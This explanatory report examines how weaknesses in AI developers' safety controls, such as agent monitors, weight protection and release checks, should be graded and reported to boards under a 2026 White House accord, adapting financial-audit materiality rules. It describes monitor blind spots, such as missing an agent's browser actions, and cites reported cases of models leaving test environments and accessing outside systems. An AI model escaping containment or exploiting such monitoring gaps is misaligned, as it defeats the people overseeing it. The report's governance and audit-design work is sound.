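# Reporting weaknesses in AI developers' safety controls to their boards and overseers

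## Who checks an AI developer's safety controls, and who hears the results?

A safety control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI model. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, depend on these controls to keep their models from breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. Controls sometimes fail, and the people who first notice a failure rarely have the authority to delay a product or fund a repair. Someone has to judge how serious the weakness is and report it in writing to those who supervise the company's management.

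For decades, accountants have checked companies' financial records and reported the results. AI companies are only starting to arrange similar checks of their safety controls. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to have outsiders assess their safety controls and to give the results to a committee of directors.

### What a safety control is, and how one fails

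The idea comes from business management, where "internal control" has a settled meaning. Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Control* defines it as a process that gives reasonable assurance that an organisation will meet its objectives, such as accurate reporting and compliance with the law. The assurance is only "reasonable" because no set of controls removes every risk. Safety controls have a different objective, preventing harm from a model, but they can't remove every risk either.

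One example is the monitoring of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running code. While the agent works, a second program (often another AI model) checks the record of its actions for forbidden ones, such as an attempt to open files unrelated to the task. When the monitor finds one, it stops the agent or alerts an employee.

Another control protects the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards. The developer therefore limits who can access the files, logs every access, and may require two people to approve any copy.

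A release check comes at the end of development. Staff test whether a new model can, for example, give real help with making a chemical weapon. They compare the results with the limits in the company's safety framework, its published policy on the risks it assesses and the controls it will have in place. If the results exceed those limits, the company holds the model back or adds safeguards before releasing it.

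Any of these controls can be badly designed, so that it would fail even if everyone followed the procedure exactly. People or machines can also fail to carry out a well-designed control. The table gives invented examples of both.

| Control | Flaw in the design | Flaw in the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring of AI agents | The monitor reads the commands an agent types, and misses what the agent does in a web browser | The monitor raises alerts at weekends, and nobody reads them until Monday |
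| Protection of model weights | One administrator can grant both of the two approvals | Two people must approve each copy, and the second approves without looking |
| Release check | Staff test an early version, and the company releases a later one | The procedure demands a test of the final version, and the team skips it to meet the launch date |

Flaws in a control's design and flaws in its operation are found in different ways. A reader with the procedure and a diagram of the system can often spot a design flaw in an afternoon. Evidence of how a control operates builds up over time in logs, sign-offs and the memories of staff, so whoever checks it needs records from weeks or months of ordinary use. The two kinds of flaw also need different repairs. For example, retraining the weekend shift does not fix a monitor that has no access to the browser.

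Incidents at AI developers preceded the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The safety control in such cases is the barrier around the test. It can fail because its designers left a route open or because someone configured a sound barrier incorrectly, and a director who knows only that a model got out cannot tell which happened.

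### The people who check

Several groups of people may look at the same control, and they do different jobs. Take the agent monitor again.

The company's own safety team usually builds the monitor, runs it and answers its alerts, so it knows the monitor best. But the team also chose the design and works for managers who may want to release the product, so its members would struggle to judge the monitor impartially.

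Internal audit is a separate group of employees who check other employees' controls. An internal auditor might pull forty alerts from the last quarter and find out who read each one, how long that took, and what the person did next. The group's value depends on its independence from the people it checks, so the head of internal audit commonly has direct access to the board.

Reviewers come from outside the company, and some are evaluators, who test models or safeguards directly. An evaluator might instruct an agent to copy a forbidden file without setting off the monitor, repeat this a few hundred times in different ways, and count the successes. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time, with access to internal systems and staff, and so can ask an engineer why an alert went unanswered or examine an unreleased model that the company uses internally.

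An auditor starts from a claim or a standard. If the company has stated that staff review every serious alert within 24 hours, the auditor gathers the records, interviews the people concerned and concludes whether the statement is true. The auditor may use an evaluator's tests, but those tests produce measurements, such as a finding that 7 attempts in 200 got past the monitor. The auditor needs a criterion to conclude whether that rate is good enough.

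Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that frontier developers carry out much of their own safety testing, which can leave a company as both the maker of a model and its main assessor. This is an old objection to self-assessment, and hiring an outside reviewer reduces the problem without removing it. Disputes over reviewers' independence mostly start from the difference between an evaluator whom the company hires and pays and one whom a government agency appoints. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* makes this distinction but allows that an evaluator paid by the company can still do a meaningful review.

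### Boards, committees and outside overseers

A company's board of directors supervises its management. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it has the final say on the largest decisions. Most directors of a big company serve part-time and meet a few times a year. They divide the work among committees of a few directors, each responsible for one area, such as executive pay or the company's accounts. A committee usually counts as independent if its members don't work for the company and have no other close ties to its management.

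Management can also have overseers outside the company, usually a regulator with legal powers. The United States has no federal regulator assigned to supervise the promises in the Accord. The closest equivalent is the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. President Donald Trump announced it on 4 October 2026. He gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The group soon told AI companies to report incidents to it, as Stan wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A weakness that nobody has yet exploited may not count, because an incident is something that has already happened.

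A company's board has the most authority over its safety controls but less first-hand knowledge of them than almost anyone else in the company. Directors cannot read a million lines of agent logs, and few would know what to look for in them. They rely on what other people tell them about a control, and those people usually work for the managers whose performance is in question. The board can be misinformed even if the chief executive doesn't lie, because each layer of management shortens the account a little and leaves out problems it expects to fix soon.

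Nvidia, which signed the Accord and makes the chips that run most frontier models, offers a recent example from export controls. According to an Observer opinion article, *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026), the company disclosed in May 2026 that it had no chief compliance officer and that the chief executive's own team reviewed compliance risk. Later that year, during a federal criminal inquiry involving a buyer of its hardware, the board announced that a new compliance chief would report to the board. Within a week, it placed the officer under the chief executive instead. The officer's duties might be the same either way, but under the second arrangement, bad news about the chief executive's decisions passes through the chief executive's office before it reaches a director. The case shows how easily a company can change its reporting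 lines, although the article, which argues for a particular reform, does not show that any report failed to reach the board because of the change.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the Accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which his company SpaceX now owns. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

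Each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording.

1. The company implements internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. The signatories named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to cover, and added that models must not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
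2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company remediates any issues, which means repairing them.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same question from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work. It is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

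The fourth layer matters most for reporting because it connects the other three to people with power over management. Without it, an external auditor could deliver a damning assessment to the executives who had approved the control, and the matter could end there. Under the signatories' wording, the committee hears from the reviewers as well as the company's own teams, so directors can compare the two accounts. The wording does not prohibit management from seeing a reviewer's draft first or asking for changes to it.

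The second and third layers concern only whether controls are operating as intended, and a badly designed control can do that. The monitor that misses the browser, for example, is operating as its designers intended. The signatories did promise "robust" controls in the first layer, and a sensible auditor would take that as a reason to examine design as well. But they gave no one the explicit job of judging whether the controls were well designed.

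The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding." According to National Law Review, it carries no penalties and involves no government certification. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Some states have already acted, with Illinois requiring safety audits and California setting up a process to validate AI auditors.

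The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The board committee's deadline is less firm, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord, according to the White House statement reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

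The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, the best criterion for judging a company is likely to be its own safety framework. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed that standards for auditing internal controls need developing, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. The companies under audit will thus have a large influence on any common standards. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, notes that the "critical areas" the new controls must monitor still lack a full definition.

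The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). If a committee meets in late January, its company's auditor may well have nothing to report yet.

### Which weaknesses should reach the committee?

The Accord contains no reporting requirements, as National Law Review notes, and no instructions on what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The closest thing to a rule on what the committee should hear is the phrase "any issues identified".

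If "any" means every issue, the committee will receive more than it can review. A monitor that checks a million agent actions a week and wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms a week, or about 13,000 between quarterly board meetings. Real alarms, and the staff's mistakes in handling them, would be mixed in with the false ones. Part-time directors cannot review that many, so someone will have to choose what they see. If management chooses, the directors will again know only what management tells them, despite the fourth layer. Financial auditors deal with this by grading weaknesses and reporting the more serious ones to the directors. The Accord has no grades, so an engineer closing one alert too early and a flaw that lets any employee copy the model's weights both count as "issues".

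The signatories wrote in the Accord's opening lines that companies should make sure issues are "promptly identified and resolved". That wording sets no deadline for telling the committee. If an evaluator found the flaw in the protection of the weights the day after a quarterly meeting, the directors could wait three months to hear of it without anyone having broken the Accord.

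## How do financial auditors grade and report weak controls?

Financial auditors in the United States already grade weak controls, and rules set who must be told about each grade and by when. These rules are based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act requires the managers of a listed company to assess the controls over its accounts every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the auditors' standards and inspects their work.

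Two of the standards, both from the PCAOB, deal with weak controls. *AS 2201* applies when an auditor examines both the accounts and the controls behind them. *AS 1305* applies when the auditor examines only the accounts and comes across a weak control.

The danger in both cases is a misstatement, a wrong or missing figure in the accounts. Misstatements can come from arithmetic errors, misapplied accounting rules or fraud, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019). The controls against them are often mundane. An employee might compare the company's cash records with the bank's each month, or a manager might approve every payment above a certain sum.

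### The three grades

The lowest grade is the control deficiency, which exists when "the design or operation of a control does not allow" employees to prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. A necessary control that is missing is a deficiency in design, while a control performed by someone who lacks the authority or competence to do it properly is a deficiency in operation.

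The most serious grade is a material weakness, a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves "a reasonable possibility" that the company's controls will not prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time. Roughly, a misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to investors.

A significant deficiency is the middle grade. It is less severe than a material weakness but "important enough to merit attention by those responsible for oversight". This definition sets no threshold for likelihood or size. Auditors assign the grade by deciding whether the overseers ought to know about the flaw.

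Auditors of US companies outside the PCAOB's rules, such as most private companies, follow *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Its definitions are almost the same as the PCAOB's, except that a good control must "detect and correct" a misstatement, not just detect it.

British auditors use fewer grades. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 265* (2025), the UK version of a standard that many countries use, separates significant deficiencies from ordinary ones but has no "material weakness" grade. Auditors do not give an opinion on the controls under this standard, so they have less need for a threshold between passing and failing.

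### When an error is material

The US legal test of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). TSC's board had asked shareholders to approve the sale of the company's assets to its largest shareholder. Northway, another shareholder, sued because the documents sent to shareholders left out facts about the buyer's influence over TSC. The Court ruled that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In 1988 the Court extended the test to decisions about buying and selling shares, and people now usually refer to a "reasonable investor" instead of a "reasonable shareholder".

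A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, thought this standard was too low. He warned that managers afraid of lawsuits would disclose everything and bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

Auditors set a threshold to plan their work, and many start with 5 percent of the company's profit before tax. For a company that earns $200 million, that is $10 million. If profits are small or erratic, they may use about 0.5 to 1 percent of revenue or total assets instead. These percentages are professional conventions and are not set by statute.

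In 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, objected to the way some companies and auditors used such percentages. Their Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 accepts a percentage as a first step but not as the whole analysis. A misstatement well below 5 percent can hide a company's failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keep the company within the terms of a bank loan, or push profits just past the level at which managers receive a bonus. A reasonable investor would want to know about any of these. The SEC's staff were also concerned about small errors that managers make on purpose, because deliberately misstating profit by even 1 percent is evidence about the managers' honesty.

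Under AS 2201, auditors judge materiality the same way for controls as for the accounts. They therefore need to consider both the size and the kind of error that a weak control could let through.

### From a flaw to a grade

An auditor who learns of a deficiency must evaluate how severe it is, starting with likelihood. The phrase "reasonable possibility" refers to an older accounting standard on uncertain losses such as lawsuits, which sorts future events into remote, reasonably possible and probable. An event is remote if its chance is slight. Anything more likely meets the test, which is a fairly low threshold, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate a percentage. The PCAOB lists factors to consider, including how easily someone could steal the asset, how much judgement goes into the figure, and whether other controls depend on the deficient one.

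The auditor then considers how large the resulting error could be. This depends on how much money passes through the account and how many transactions the flaw affects, both now and in future periods. An overstatement usually can't exceed the recorded amount. If a company records $30 million of goods in its warehouse, it can't have overstated them by more than $30 million, even if the warehouse is empty. An understatement has no such limit, because an unrecorded debt could be any size. Small errors are also often more likely than large ones, and whether a flaw is a material weakness depends on the chance of a material error. A control that will almost certainly let through errors of a few hundred dollars may therefore still be a minor problem.

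A compensating control, meaning a second control that limits the damage when another fails, can make a weakness less severe, but only if it is precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material. A director who briefly reviews the annual totals would notice if half the revenue were missing, but that review does little to compensate for a broken check on individual invoices.

Finally, the auditor has to consider deficiencies together, because several that affect the same account, or the same part of the control system, can add up to a material weakness even if each one is minor. The auditor also asks whether "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs" would be satisfied with the controls. If not, the auditor treats the deficiency as an indicator of a material weakness.

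None of this depends on whether an error has occurred. The PCAOB states that a material weakness can exist even when a company's accounts are correct. An auditor who finds no errors in the accounts therefore cannot conclude that the controls work, because it may be that nobody made a mistake that year. The auditor has to test the controls directly. A reviewer who applied this rule to AI could report a flaw in a monitor before any agent had got past it.

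Under the Financial Reporting Council's UK standard, the significance of a weakness depends "not only on whether a misstatement has actually occurred" but also on how likely one is and how large it could be. An actual misstatement therefore counts as evidence that a weakness is significant, but a weakness can be significant without one.

### A worked example

A hypothetical software company earns $200 million a year before tax. Its auditor sets the materiality threshold at 5 percent of that, or $10 million. Supplying a licence costs the company almost nothing, so every dollar of sales it records too early adds about a dollar to this year's profit. To prevent this, an accountant reads each December contract and confirms that the licence has started before the company records the sale.

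The auditor discovers that the accountant skipped the overseas office's contracts, which are worth $24 million. The auditor reads them all and finds every date correct, but the control is still deficient. Salespeople earn bonuses on annual sales, so they have a reason to date contracts early, and the chance of an error is more than slight. The error could reach $24 million, more than twice the threshold. On these facts the company has a material weakness, even though its accounts contain no error.

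Suppose the finance chief phones overseas customers before closing the books to confirm the start date of every contract above $2 million. If the auditor tests this procedure and finds it reliable, only the smaller contracts remain unprotected. Those total $5 million, so the flaw alone could no longer cause a $10 million error. The auditor would probably still call it a significant deficiency, given the bonuses. If the finance chief instead looked only for gaps of more than $15 million between overseas sales and the budget, the grade would not change, because a $12 million error could pass unnoticed.

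The auditor also finds that nobody checks whether the domestic office records the refunds it owes to customers, which come to about $7 million. Unrecorded refunds inflate sales, so this flaw affects the same revenue figure as the overseas contracts. It is below the threshold by itself, but the same bonuses could tempt both offices to overstate sales in the same year. Together the two flaws expose $12 million, so the auditor may well have to report a material weakness after all.

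Real cases are harder to grade, mostly because the amounts at risk are less certain. Two competent auditors could apply the standards and still disagree about whether $5 million of unchecked contracts deserves the committee's attention.

### Indicators of a material weakness

Some events point to a material weakness regardless of the arithmetic. The PCAOB names four in particular:

- Someone identifies fraud by senior management, whether or not the amount is material.
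- The company restates earlier accounts, which means that it publishes them again to correct a material misstatement.
- The auditor finds a material misstatement in the current accounts, and the circumstances indicate that the company's own controls would have missed it.
- The audit committee does not supervise the company's financial reporting and controls effectively.

Small frauds by executives matter because executives can override most controls. A finance chief who invents $900 of travel expenses barely affects a large company's accounts, but much of the control system relies on that person's honesty.

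When the auditor finds a misstatement, the company can correct it before publication, and investors then see accurate accounts. But the weakness in the company's controls remains, because the auditor's work doesn't count as one of those controls.

The audit committee is the group of directors responsible for overseeing the accounts and, at listed companies, for hiring the auditor. Its inclusion on the list is awkward for auditors, who may have to judge the people who decide whether to rehire them. An auditor who concludes that the committee's oversight is ineffective must tell the full board in writing.

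The UK standard's list of signs of a significant deficiency includes management's failure to fix one that the auditor reported earlier. The Financial Reporting Council allows that management may have a rational reason, such as a repair that would cost more than it is worth. The auditor must still report the deficiency, even if management already knows about it and has decided to accept it.

### Who hears what, and by when

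The table sets out the PCAOB's rules for an audit that covers both accounts and controls.

| Finding | Who must hear of it | Form and deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material weakness | Management and the audit committee | In writing, before the auditor issues the report on controls |
| Significant deficiency | The audit committee and management | In writing; the committee must hear in a timely manner and before the report |
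| Lesser deficiency | Management gets the details, and the audit committee learns that management has them | In writing to management; the committee must hear in a timely manner and before the report |
| Ineffective audit committee | The full board | In writing |

If an auditor finds a problem early in the year, a deadline of "before the report" can mean a long wait. For audits of the accounts alone, the PCAOB therefore tells auditors to report during the audit when timely communication is important, which they judge by how significant the matter is and how urgently someone needs to act. No fixed number of days applies. British auditors may first raise a significant deficiency orally so that repairs can start, but they must then follow up in writing.

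Auditors normally tell management everything they tell the committee. The UK standard makes an exception for findings that cast doubt on management's integrity or competence. For example, if the evidence suggests that the chief executive broke the law, it may be wrong to send them the letter, and the auditor can report only to the directors.

Management must also report weaknesses to the auditor. Under AS 2201, the auditor obtains a written statement from management that it has disclosed every deficiency it found in its own assessment and has separately identified the significant deficiencies and material weaknesses. Management must also state which problems from earlier audits remain unresolved. If management refuses to sign, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

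Material weaknesses reach the public as well. If a company has even one, neither management nor the auditor may call its controls effective, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion addressed to the shareholders and the board. If management leaves the weakness out of its own assessment, the auditor must disclose the omission in the report, describe the weakness, and explain its actual and potential effect on the accounts. Significant deficiencies stay private. Under AS 1305, the auditor's letter about them must state that it is intended solely for the board, the audit committee, management and others inside the company, though it may also name a regulator entitled to a copy.

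The choice between the top two grades therefore determines whether a company fails publicly or receives a confidential letter. In the worked example, the company's managers would have a strong reason to argue that the two flaws were unrelated, or that the finance chief's phone calls covered more contracts than they did.

### The ban on reporting that nothing was found

The PCAOB tells auditors who notice no significant deficiencies during an audit not to write the committee a letter saying so. Its stated reason is that readers might misunderstand how little assurance such a letter gives.

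In an audit of controls, the auditor plans the work to find material weaknesses and has no duty to search for anything less severe. AS 2201 even lets auditors leave a control untested if its failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement. Auditors do report the lesser deficiencies they happen to notice. But a director who read "no significant deficiencies found" would probably assume the auditor had searched thoroughly for them, so AS 2201 bars auditors from reporting that they noted no deficiencies below the level of a material weakness.

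The search for weak controls is narrower still when the auditor examines only the accounts. The ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, points out that international standards do not require auditors to set out to find control deficiencies. For example, an auditor might check every large invoice directly and never test the invoicing controls.

Auditors who report deficiencies must also explain these limits. Under AS 1305, the letter must state that the audit's objective was to report on the accounts, not to provide assurance on the controls. The UK standard requires a similar explanation. Auditors may add that more extensive work might have revealed more deficiencies, or shown that some of the reported ones did not need reporting.

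The ban does not stop auditors, in an audit of the accounts alone, from issuing a separate report on whether they noted any *material weaknesses*. An interpretation that the PCAOB's *AI 12* keeps in force allows this, but the report has to define the term and repeat that the audit was not meant to provide assurance on the controls. AU-C 265 makes the same distinction. It is a little odd, because an audit of the accounts isn't a search for material weaknesses either, and a careless reader could be falsely reassured by this report too.

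When an audit of controls results in a clean opinion, the auditor has reasonable assurance that no material weakness existed on a particular date. The auditor must still warn in the report that controls may fail to prevent or detect misstatements and may become inadequate as conditions change.

### How well the system has worked

It is hard to measure how many weaknesses go unreported because nobody has a list of them. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose misstatements they could trace to weak controls, so the weaknesses had certainly existed. They then examined the reports on controls that had accompanied the original, incorrect accounts.

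Only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The proportion reporting a material weakness fell over the years of the study.

Incentives seem to explain part of this. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside funding, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Companies were more likely to report if they had recently changed their auditor or management, or if their auditor had put in more effort.

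The two-thirds figure covers only companies that restated their accounts, so it is not the share of all material weaknesses that auditors miss. A company that reports a weakness early and repairs it may never need to restate, and then it would not be in the sample. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not hold for weaknesses that never led to a restatement. Weaknesses are also easier to see in hindsight. Still, investors received no warning in most of the sampled cases, which are the ones where a warning would have been most useful to them.

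In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and their colleague Biyu Wu examined what happened to the companies that did give a warning. They looked at 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Some of the 525 may have had sound controls and made an error anyway, but 314 of them admitted to control weaknesses when they restated. Among the companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, about 30 percent (134 of 448) had done so in advance, close to the earlier result.

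The companies that had given a warning were 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class-action lawsuit than those that had not, and 15 to 26 percent more likely to lose a chief executive or finance chief within a year. The SEC was about 6 percent more likely to act against them. The researchers accounted for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. They attribute the results to early reports making it hard for managers to plead ignorance later. The companies that reported may have differed in ways the study did not measure, but it found no sign that the law punished companies for staying silent.

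The PCAOB also inspects a selection of audits each year and publishes the results. In the most serious category of deficiency, the auditor signed its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both without enough evidence, according to the PCAOB's (2026) report on KPMG. The "Big Four" firms, KPMG, Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers, audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the US stock market by value. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 26 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023. The share fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on a Columbia Law School blog.

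The article questions whether better auditing explains all of the latest drop. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and the chance that luck produced the fall from 2024 to 2025 is about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge the findings in a draft inspection report, and the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the firms improved or the inspectors' findings were weakened. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in a year, credits its investments in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. At Grant Thornton, a smaller firm, inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 9 of 27 audits.

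These rates don't measure how often companies have weak controls. Inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risky areas, so the results may not represent an audit firm's work as a whole. A finding means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to know whether the client had a material weakness. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit profession, says the client did not necessarily have one.

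The SEC may soon reduce the number of companies that need such an opinion. In May 2026 it proposed new size categories under which about 81 percent of reporting companies could skip the auditor's check on their controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. These small companies account for about 6.5 percent of the market value of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would make an exemption for small and new companies the norm.

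## When is a weakness in a safety control serious enough to report to the board?

Financial auditors call a fact material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a fact that would probably matter to a reasonable director deciding whether to release a model, keep using it inside the company, or pay for a repair. The calculations accountants use to judge materiality are harder to adapt to AI safety than this definition.

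An accountant can start from 5 percent of profit because profits and errors are both amounts of money. Safety reviewers have no common unit for the harms they worry about, which include financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from biological weapons and violations of privacy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed method for adding these up. It also says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

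Accountants also have a long record of past misstatements to learn from, while there is little or no record of rare and severe AI accidents. The possible loss is not capped by any amount in the company's books, as with the damage a stolen model could do. Some harms, such as deaths, are also irreversible, whereas a company can restate wrong accounts.

No profession has yet settled how serious a weakness in a safety control must be to report to the board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that finance has materiality thresholds, while AI auditors have no consensus on how big a change in a system should trigger a fresh assessment. The White House Accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review. Auditors will therefore have to choose a threshold themselves. They could report weaknesses based on the harm that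 might follow, the effect on the developer's claims and decisions, or the departure from the developer's safety framework. Alternatively, they could report every weakness.

### Possible harm

A reviewer could report any weakness that might lead to harm above a fixed size, and could take that size from existing rules on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU rules, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident.

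This threshold is attractive because the controls exist to prevent harm. It applies equally to all developers, regardless of what they have promised, and directors can understand why 50 deaths matter without technical training.

The threshold is hard to apply whether or not the reviewer considers probability. If the reviewer ignores probability, almost every weakness meets it, because nearly any broken control on a capable model could be the first step toward an accident that kills 50 people. If the reviewer includes probability, someone has to estimate it, and nobody knows what it is. Suppose a weakness could contribute to an accident killing 1,000 people. If the chance of that accident is one in a thousand each year, the expected toll is one death a year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death every thousand years. Two competent experts could hold these two views,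 and there is no history of such accidents to show which is right.

Reviewers can ask a panel of experts for estimates, as other industries do when data are scarce. Ziosi and colleagues say researchers have barely explored the limits of this method for frontier AI. They also warn that a numerical risk score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

There are two partial ways around the problem. One is to shift the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A reviewer could likewise assume that a weakness could lead to severe harm until the evidence shows otherwise, though this would make the report longer.

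The other way is to count what else would have to go wrong for the weakness to cause harm. If a flaw lets any employee copy the model's weights, one dishonest employee is enough, whereas a flaw in a backup alarm matters only if the main alarm also fails during an attack. This gives a rough ranking of weaknesses without percentages, but it assumes that the remaining barriers don't all fail for the same reason.

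A limit of 50 deaths is also too high to use alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index describes a growing number of lawsuits over deaths by suicide, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged users to harm themselves. A board would want to know about a broken safeguard that contributed to even one such death.

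### Effect on claims and decisions

A reviewer can ask whether the weakness undermines one of the developer's safety claims, or would have changed a decision to release a model. This test is the closest to the investor test, and it takes much less guesswork than estimating harm. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe for internal use because it is bad at planning a deception and because a monitor would catch it if it tried. A reviewer who finds a hole in the monitor needs to judge whether the model's poor planning is enough to support the safety claim by itself, which doesn't require knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

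METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, judged in March that none of the flaws it had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems severely undermined the major claims in the company's published risk report.

A flaw can therefore be worth fixing without overturning the main claims. Whether it overturns them depends on how strong they are, since a claim of zero risk is much easier to contradict than a claim of low risk. In a separate review of the same risk report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

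METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of the support for its conclusion therefore came from that record, not from the controls. A reviewer who grades weaknesses by their effect on a conclusion should tell directors what else supports the conclusion, because one major incident could suddenly remove the support that such a record provides.

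Versions of this test are already in use. OpenAI has committed to updating its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" its grounds for accepting the risks. METR (2026) promised to publish a new version of its review if Anthropic's final text contained changes that "materially affect our opinions". OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A reviewer with access to those conditions could check each weakness against them. However, OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so it is hard for an outsider to show that any single fact would have changed the decision.

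The main objection is that the test is only as strict as the developer's claims. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies rarely put numbers on the thresholds in their safety frameworks, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. If a developer says only that it has "appropriate monitoring", a broken monitor will almost never make that claim false. The test can also put developers that make precise claims at a disadvantage. If one company promises to record 99.9 percent of its agents' sessions, another promises "robust oversight", and both record 95 percent, only the first has a false claim to report.

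The reviewer can partly fix this by examining decisions as well as claims. Directors and executives usually base their approval of a release on a memo or slides, which the reviewer can ask to see. Better still, the reviewer can ask management to write down, before testing begins, which results would delay the release. Brundage and colleagues make a similar recommendation for audits in general, that auditors register their questions, measurements and pass marks in advance so that nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the results. Managers who badly want to release a model could still set a very low pass mark, but the directors would be able to see it.

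### Departure from the safety framework

A reviewer can judge a weakness against the company's safety framework, which the company published before anyone found the weakness. Management therefore has little basis for claiming that the reviewer invented the standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against their own stated policies, as well as against regulations and good industry practice. Illinois lawmakers have taken a similar approach with the phrase "material deviations".

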